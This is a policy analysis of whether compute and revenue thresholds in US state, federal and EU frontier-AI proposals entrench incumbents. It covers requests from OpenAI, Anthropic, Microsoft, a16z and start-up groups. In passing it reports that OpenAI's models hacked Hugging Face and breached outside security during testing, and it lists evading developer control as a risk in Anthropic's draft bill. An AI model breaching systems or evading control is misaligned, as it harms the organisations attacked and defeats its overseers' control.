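The best evidence for the regulatory-moat argument is the testimony of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. CSIS notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models that year.

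Altman told the senators that a compute threshold would be easier than a capability threshold, but that it would have to change over time and might fall as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a capability threshold, and gave as examples a model that could persuade or manipulate people and a model that could help create new biological agents. He wanted a different framework for less capable models, so that regulation would not stop start-ups, researchers and open-source developers.

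The two examples would have produced very different laws. Chatbots could already write persuasive text in 2023, so a persuasion test, read literally, might have covered many small companies, while a test based on new biological agents would probably have covered none. The next month OpenAI told the Commerce Department that it supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models, which suggests the company did not mean to include GPT-4.

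Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft published a policy paper in which it asked for licences for the developers of highly capable models and for the operators of the data centres that run them. Microsoft gave no FLOP figure, but said it meant a small number of frontier models, not the existing range of models from companies, universities and open-source projects. Microsoft would have needed both kinds of licence. A smaller cloud company would also have needed a data centre licence before it could compete to run the most advanced models.

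Anthropic asked for testing rather than licences. In June 2023 it told the Commerce Department that developers should report large training runs to the government and that outside experts should test models before release. In July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the same Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. Anthropic did not say how large a training run had to be to require reporting.

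Other large firms disagreed. Google told the Commerce Department that it would rather have existing agencies regulate AI, with a standards body coordinating them, than have a single AI regulator. IBM's witness at Altman's hearing asked the senators to regulate uses of AI.

The licensing proposals fit the moat argument because a licence is the strictest requirement available, and a company refused one is kept out of the market. The exemptions for small developers don't remove this advantage for incumbents, since OpenAI had little to fear from companies far behind it, and a newcomer would have needed a licence just as it became a serious competitor. But neither OpenAI nor Microsoft asked for a low threshold, and both would have been among the first companies to need a licence.

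OpenAI also abandoned the idea. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that a European-style system of prior government approval would be "disastrous".

### The reporting rule and the limit on chips

President Biden's 2023 executive order gave firms a federal threshold to comment on by requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also required the Commerce Department to keep the technical conditions for reporting up to date, and in September 2024 the department invited comments on its plan for quarterly reports.

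The best-documented complaint, from three trade associations, was about the hours of paperwork. It gets no threshold score because it concerned the burden of the requirement, not the threshold. It is unclear whether any leading developer asked for a different threshold. Accepting 10^26 would have placed little burden on developers at the time, because the first known model above it appeared only after President Trump had revoked the order.

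In spring 2025 Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to tighten a threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that mostly restricted other companies. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and let each buyer in the middle tier order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips without a licence. Anthropic argued that smugglers could exploit these smaller orders and asked the department to lower the limit. It also asked the department to let middle-tier countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments.

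A lower limit would have brought more buyers under review without restricting what Anthropic could buy in the United States. If it had prevented smuggling to China, it would also have hurt Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic. The request therefore fits the moat argument and concern about national security equally well. The lower limit would not have raised costs for an American start-up.

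### Preemption without a federal threshold

If Congress preempts the state laws and enacts nothing in their place, no developer will be covered. The House came close to this in 2025 with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI and Meta supported federal preemption that year. Google asked for federal leadership on issues including copyright, export controls and development standards, and warned that state rules could hinder innovation. The institute mentions no threshold in any of these positions. In March, OpenAI had told the White House that developers should get relief from state bills in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. That arrangement would have no threshold,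 because a company could decline to join.

These requests are hard to reconcile with a wish to burden rivals, because they would have freed the leading firms' competitors from state rules too. They fit well with a wish to avoid regulatory burdens, though a company may also want preemption because it prefers one set of rules to many.

Anthropic opposed preemption in 2025, when Amodei argued that states should keep the power to set transparency and safety standards. It softened its position in September, when it said in endorsing SB 53 that a federal law would be better than a patchwork of state laws.

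The White House also sought to preempt state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court, and on 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in a legislative framework, for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CSIS's summary of the framework mentions no compute or revenue threshold.

A higher threshold would probably not have satisfied the administration. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's HB 286. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. These thresholds are essentially the same as California's and exempt nearly all developers.

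### The thresholds in the House bills

House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have written the main federal bills. They released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. According to *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a company would count as a frontier developer only if it had trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and had more than $50 million in revenue the previous year. A large frontier developer would need more than $500 million.

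The $50 million test would have covered fewer developers than the state laws do. A start-up with a model above 10^26 FLOP and $30 million in revenue must file basic reports in California, but under the House draft it would have had no duties as a frontier developer. The draft would also have suspended for three years state laws on how companies build AI models (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A group of 203 state lawmakers opposed the suspension in a letter of 16 June.

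The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the state laws. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary on the bill, describes three tiers of developer:

- Frontier developers have the lightest duties.
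- Large developers must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it.
- Very large developers must in addition hire licensed organisations to judge whether the framework is good enough. A company is in this tier only if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.

The top tier puts the most expensive duty on the richest companies, which is the opposite of what a firm would want if it were trying to keep out competitors. Republican Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it focuses on a "handful of companies". According to the commentary, the bill could still hurt entrants because only a few organisations may qualify as assessors, and a growing company could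 run out of money while waiting months for a review.

The same commentary cites a September Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI would presumably be in the top tier, so it was supporting duties that would apply to itself. It is not established whether OpenAI asked the sponsors to change any tiers.

### OpenAI's federal proposals

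OpenAI published its own federal plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), two days before the House draft appeared. OpenAI asked Congress to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois and then preempt state laws that address the same frontier safety risks. Under the plan, large developers would hire an independent auditor every year, as in Illinois. CAISI, the federal testing body, would also evaluate the most capable models before public release.

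This evaluation is much weaker than the licence Altman wanted in 2023. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release, and if it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the requirement would therefore bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines.

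OpenAI left the threshold for others to define, referring only to "the most capable" models and to developers above "specified capability thresholds". It said it didn't want to create unnecessary barriers for start-ups or lock the industry's present structure into law. Khan calls this protection "asserted rather than engineered", because the cost of audits and evaluations would be a barrier to start-ups trying to reach the frontier. In her view, nobody can say whether the plan protects newcomers or incumbents until Congress sets the threshold and decides who pays.

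The plan could also temporarily reduce coverage, whatever the threshold. Khan warns that Congress could preempt the state laws quickly, but that CAISI would need years to develop the evaluations meant to replace them.

OpenAI made a stronger appeal on 9 September, after its models had hacked Hugging Face. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory, capability-based national rules and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He wanted the rules to cover "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, but not start-ups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. He also argued against using safety rules to restrict open models, many of which compete with OpenAI's on price.

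OpenAI's June plan asked for reports only on incidents involving deployed models. By September the company also wanted developers to notify any organisation whose security their models had breached during development or testing, which would widen coverage in one respect.

OpenAI again gave no figure, so it is unclear whether the number of companies covered would grow or shrink. Khan currently counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If Congress took "handful" to mean those five, the federal law might cover fewer companies than the state laws it replaced. A capability test could cover a cheap but powerful model that a compute threshold would miss, although the requirement that its developer be well resourced might still exempt it.

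### Anthropic's lower threshold

Anthropic (2026) did give numbers in the framework it published on 10 June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the state laws, and that also have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic added that a capability threshold might make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

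The proposal is wider than the state laws in some respects and narrower in others. The companies in this table are invented.

| Company | Duties in California | Duties under Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, $200 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI research spending | None | All |
| Start-up with a model at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $30 million in revenue and $400 million in AI research spending | Transparency and incident reports | None |
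| Oil company with a model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $100 billion in revenue but almost none from AI, and $300 million in AI research spending | All | None |
| Leading developer with $10 billion in AI revenue, a flagship at 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a smaller model at 4 × 10^25 | All, for the flagship | All, for both models |

The lower compute threshold would probably bring in few new companies, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can already afford a training run above California's threshold, which costs roughly $100 million. It would have a larger effect on the smaller models of companies already covered. Anthropic also wanted each developer's risk reports to discuss every model the developer offers to outside customers. An early version of California's SB 53 included a similar requirement, which was later removed.

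Anthropic has moved steadily towards wider coverage. In 2024 it asked California to let an agency raise the threshold, in 2025 it worried that 10^26 would miss powerful models, and in 2026 it proposed 10^25. A wish to avoid regulation cannot easily explain this, because the change would add duties for Anthropic's own models. Under the moat argument, Anthropic would want a threshold low enough to catch the companies close behind it, and the spending test would catch a well-funded rival with little revenue. But Anthropic also proposed to exempt small developers even from the basic reports they now owe in California, and most of the burden would fall on companies of its own size.

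Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that the company asked Congress not to preempt state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. Anthropic's framework defines "rigorous" as at least as strong as the strongest measures the company proposed. Even then, Anthropic wanted preemption to cover only the functions that Congress had expressly taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks. Complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits under other state laws.

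### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Anthropic's representatives took a confidential draft bill to Congress. Politico obtained the draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's report. The bill would have independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, assess developers and their models. It would also require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It would override some state laws on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and the reporting of critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

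The draft also sets a threshold that limits the government instead of the developer. Officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other part of the government could suspend a model.

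Anthropic had a recent reason to want these limits. In June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The limits would protect every covered developer, including Anthropic's rivals, so they look like burden avoidance. They get no threshold score because they concern the government's powers over covered developers, not who is covered.

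Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier labs had. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend a model.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the scope of Anthropic's draft bill. The draft classes models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

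Whether Sacks is right depends on the rest of the definition. If the draft keeps the revenue and spending tests from the June framework, it would exempt nearly all start-ups, because few earn $500 million or spend $1 billion a year on research. If it relies on compute alone, he has a strong case, since more than a hundred models may be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Anthropic has not published the text, but it told reporters that the bill represents the proposals in its framework, which suggests that the revenue and spending tests remain.

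The table scores the federal requests that concerned scope. Direction is measured against the state laws, or against having no rule where none existed.

| Who and when | Request | Kind of change | Direction | Near the line? | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May and June 2023 | Licences above a capability threshold, with no figure | Metric | Wider | Yes | Not enacted |
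| Microsoft, May 2023 | Licences for highly capable models and their data centres | Metric | Wider | Yes | Not enacted |
| Anthropic, spring 2025 | Lower the number of chips that foreign buyers can order without a licence | Number | Wider | No | Department moved to rescind the rule |
| OpenAI and Meta, 2025 | Preempt state AI laws | All of them | Narrower | Yes | Senate removed the moratorium |
| OpenAI, June and September 2026 | Capability-based rules for a handful of laboratories, with state laws preempted | Metric and entity test | Unclear, since it gave no threshold | Yes | No federal law |
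| Anthropic, June 2026 | 10^25 FLOP, with a revenue or spending test | Number and entity test | Wider for rich developers, narrower for small ones | Yes | No federal law |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | 10^25 FLOP, with some state laws preempted | Number | Unclear until the company tests are known | Yes | Bill not known to have been introduced |

### The bills after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and several of them want stronger rules than the firms have proposed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bills to ban AI superintelligence and to require a way to shut models down. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House in January.

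Trahan has already begun to rewrite the FRONTIER Act. The July version would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. On 19 November she published an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

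The trade association CCIA still wants a single national standard. At a panel on 1 December, its president, Matt Schruers, said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective and the question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. He argued that inconsistent state rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA has not said whether it would accept Trahan's version, and Schruers is not reported to have proposed a threshold.

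Her version would make a high federal threshold less valuable to firms that wanted one. If Congress set a minimum standard at 10^26 FLOP, California could still lower its own threshold to 10^25, and developers would have to meet the stricter law there. A firm that wanted fewer of its models covered would then have to persuade both Congress and each state to set a high threshold.

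## Do smaller rivals say that thresholds burden them?

If thresholds protect the leading firms, smaller rivals have reason to object. Small companies did object, most loudly to California's SB 1047, but usually through investors or associations. Some said that start-ups would have to meet the duties themselves. Others said that duties on larger companies would make it harder for start-ups to get the models they build on. Some also feared that a threshold well above today's start-ups would cover them within a few years.

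### Who spoke for the start-ups

Two investors led the campaign against SB 1047: Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young companies, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm. In June 2024, Y Combinator organised an open letter arguing that the bill could hamper open-source AI and "undermine competition", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). The letter had over 140 signatories, including companies in healthcare and finance, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Few such companies train models costing $100 million, so most signatories were probably worried about indirect effects, or about duties that would never have applied to them.

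The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) objected mainly to the penalties, including fines and possible imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities. That complaint is about how burdensome the duties are, so it gets no threshold score.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists three small companies, Elicit, Causative Labs and Depict.ai, among the bill's supporters. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), called for mandatory incident disclosure after the 2026 hack, but that request does not show where it would set a threshold.

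### Would start-ups have owed the duties themselves?

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Senator Wiener (2024) said that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups", and complained that neither investor had sent him a detailed proposal for improving it. A month later, a16z (2024) replied with 14 pages of objections but did not propose a different threshold.

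In its reply, a16z called the $100 million cost test "largely meaningless" because many AI start-ups, including several it had funded, had raised more than that to train models. But the bill counted the price of the computing used to train a single model, not the money a company had raised. Two a16z staff later estimated that as much as 90 per cent of a model's true cost comes before the final training run. On that estimate, a start-up that spent $300 million developing a model might spend only $30 million on the final run, well under the threshold.

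The complaint was valid for the few start-ups with enough money to train a frontier model. The clearest example was xAI, though its chief executive, Elon Musk, endorsed the bill.

a16z also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Under the committee's June text, however, a start-up took on a developer's duties only if its fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. a16z was right that this threshold had no dollar test, but reaching it would have cost about $30 million.

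The letter also misapplied the fine-tuning threshold. a16z said that at least three existing models exceeded it, naming Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. The compute figures for those models measure their original training. The threshold applied only to compute used to modify a model that was already covered, and according to the committee no such model existed yet.

The state laws that passed include revenue tests, so they require at most basic reports from start-ups. In California, a start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's model has no obligations, because the law counts only the compute the developer itself uses. The complaint that thresholds burden smaller companies directly is stronger in Europe, where a company that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP takes on the systemic-risk duties whatever its revenue.

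### Would the burden have reached them through a supplier?

Many start-ups build on open-weight models from larger companies. The AI Alliance coalition objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers could not shut down models that others had already downloaded. The bill's June text largely answered this objection by treating a downloaded copy as a "derivative" and requiring a shutdown capability only for derivatives that the developer controlled.

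The bill also prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or one of its derivatives could cause mass casualties or comparable harm. This duty was harder for open-weight developers to meet because derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer such as Meta cannot control those copies, so it might have stopped publishing its largest models. In a later statement, the AI Alliance said the bill would "limit startups' access to advanced models" and make them rely more on proprietary systems.

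The bill's text supports this complaint more than any other, but the AI Alliance overstated it when it said the bill seemed intended to "freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level". Because of the cost test, open developers could have trained larger models each year without being covered.

a16z raised a further risk, that start-ups could suddenly lose a model they relied on if the attorney general ordered its developer to shut it down or delete it. The bill did allow such orders, but the June text limited them to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

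SB 53 does not ban the release of risky models, so an open-weight developer in California has much less reason to withhold one. In Europe, the developer of an open-weight model above 10^25 FLOP still has systemic-risk duties, which could discourage it from publishing the model. The effect on start-ups would depend on whether other open models were nearly as good.

### Would the threshold have caught up with them?

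In *SB 1047*, an a16z podcast interview about the bill, the guest argued that better algorithms would soon let much smaller models match a 10^26 FLOP model, so the threshold would "quickly expand" to cover small developers. This was a fair criticism of the performance test in the March version of the bill, but if the threshold counted only FLOPs, better algorithms would let more models stay below it.

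By August, a16z's argument relied on the growth of training compute, which it put at 4.1-fold a year. The firm compared the bill to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that would cover today's smartphones. The comparison would work if the bill had used only a FLOP threshold, but the bill also had a cost test.

A better argument from a16z was that officials could lower the threshold. The firm claimed that nothing constrained the proposed Frontier Model Division's power to change the compute figures, but the division had to consider the scientific literature and target the models that posed the greatest risk, and it could not change the cost test. In June, however, the fine-tuning threshold had no cost test. If the division had lowered that threshold to 10^24 FLOP, a start-up could have become responsible for a covered model by spending about $1 million on modifying it. The August amendments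 reduced this danger by adding a $10 million test for fine-tuning, though it is unclear whether the agency that inherited the power could have changed that test too.

The smartphone comparison fits the EU better, since its 10^25 FLOP threshold has no cost or revenue test to exempt small companies that cross it as training gets cheaper.

### A size test, and who would benefit from it

Start-ups' investors eventually asked for a size exemption. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argued for a16z in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that legislators should base thresholds on revenue instead of compute or training cost. They said training cost is hard to determine when several companies contribute to one model. If one company spends $10 million fine-tuning a model with data that cost another company $40 million to produce, it is unclear how much the first company spent on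 the model. They also noted that the final training run of a small DeepSeek model built on Meta's Llama probably cost less than $1,000, but the model relied on research that may have cost the two companies about $1 billion.

A revenue test avoids these accounting problems, but its effect depends on where the threshold is set. Appenzeller and Perault criticised a Colorado proposal that exempted only companies with less than $5 million in revenue. They suggested as possible models a Texas bill with a $100 billion revenue threshold and a federal competition bill with a $550 billion cutoff. In May 2025, no company whose main business was AI models had revenue near $100 billion. A law with that threshold would have applied to Google and Microsoft but not to OpenAI or Anthropic.

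According to Transformer, a16z and Y Combinator both own stakes in OpenAI, so although they claim to speak for small companies, they may also want to protect a large one. The duties they opposed in SB 1047 would have applied to OpenAI too, and the revenue thresholds they suggested in 2025 would have exempted it along with the start-ups. Their arguments may still be right, and a16z had also invested in nearly 100 AI developers, many of them presumably small. But the stakes make it hard to treat their requests as evidence of what start-ups want.

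Investors' stakes in OpenAI also count somewhat against the moat argument. If these investors had expected SB 1047 to protect the company from competition, they would have had a reason to support the bill or at least stay quiet. They might still have opposed it if they expected to lose more on their other companies.

The AI Alliance has a similar problem as a representative of small developers because its members include large AI companies, according to *Bloomers 5 SB 1047 Support Update* in From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against the bill.

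The large technology companies' trade associations objected to size tests in both California and Brussels, while a16z wanted the law to exempt small companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading developers that took a clear position, agreed with a16z.

### What the European associations asked for

The German AI Association (KIBV), which represents over 580 small companies, start-ups and entrepreneurs, asked the EU in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) to delete the 10^25 presumption. It wanted regulators to identify systemic-risk models mainly by the broader criteria in an annex to the AI Act, which cover capabilities and real-world impact as well as training figures. Under its proposal, the AI Board, made up of national representatives, would publish and update indicative thresholds for each criterion.

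The German AI Association did not claim that the 10^25 threshold burdened its members. It argued that the threshold was "obsolete by design" because it covered some harmless models and missed efficient ones that might be dangerous. A firm trying only to escape regulation would have little reason to mention the models the threshold misses. But removing the presumption would immediately free every model covered only by its compute. Whether coverage later grew would depend on figures the association left to the Board.

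Its complaints about burdens concerned other parts of the Act. It quoted a legal technology company, interviewed anonymously for an earlier study, that said it could not systematically study about 1,000 pages of applicable rules. It also objected that larger customers can use contracts to shift compliance duties onto small AI suppliers. This indirect burden comes from the customer, and raising the compute threshold would not remove it.

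The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) warned that compliance costs risked "consolidating market power among large incumbents". As an example, it estimated that preparing a high-risk system costs tens of thousands of euros. Its recommendations for reforming the AI Act did not mention the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but it did ask the EU to exempt non-commercial releases under an open licence from the Act's provider duties. As worded, this would also exempt a non-commercial open model above 10^25 FLOP, which currently has systemic-risk duties.

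The table scores the requests to change scope. Investors and associations have no entry for distance from the line.

| Who and when | Request | Kind of change | Direction | Near the line? | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller and Perault for a16z, May 2025 | Use revenue instead of compute or training cost | Entity test | Narrower at the levels suggested | – | State laws added a $500 million revenue test but kept compute |
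| European AI Forum, October 2025 | Exempt non-commercial open-source releases from provider duties | Exemptions | Narrower | – | Not established |
| German AI Association, March 2026 | Delete the 10^25 presumption and rely on broader criteria | Metric | Unclear, since the new thresholds were left open | – | Presumption unchanged |

None of these groups asked for a higher FLOP threshold, and this record contains no such request from an individual small developer. Mistral came closest in 2023, when it asked the EU to regulate applications instead of models.

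### Have entrants held models back?

No new entrant has been shown to have delayed or withheld a model because of a compute or revenue threshold. a16z came closest to giving an example when it wrote in its letter that Apple and Meta had decided in 2024 not to offer some AI products in the EU because of its regulations. Neither company is a new entrant, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. The article a16z cited on Apple attributed the company's decision to the EU's "big tech law", which is separate from the AI Act.

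The European AI Forum said that regulatory uncertainty risked pushing young companies to relocate or delay product launches, but it named no company. In a conversation published by Lawfare, Perault agreed that a start-up might avoid growing quickly so as not to cross a legal threshold. This incentive is plausible, particularly where a company would take on many duties at once, but its plausibility is not evidence that any company has acted on it.

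The lack of cases is weak evidence that thresholds are harmless, because SB 1047 never took effect, the New York and Illinois laws start in January 2027, and companies seldom announce that they have abandoned a training run. Models trained to just under 10^25 FLOP would suggest that developers were avoiding the EU's duties, but many developers do not publish their training compute, and outside estimates are often too rough to show whether a model is just below or just above the threshold. Mistral apparently crossed 10^25 FLOP with Large 2 and later signed the EU's Code of Practice, which suggests that it meant to stay in the market and comply rather than avoid the threshold.
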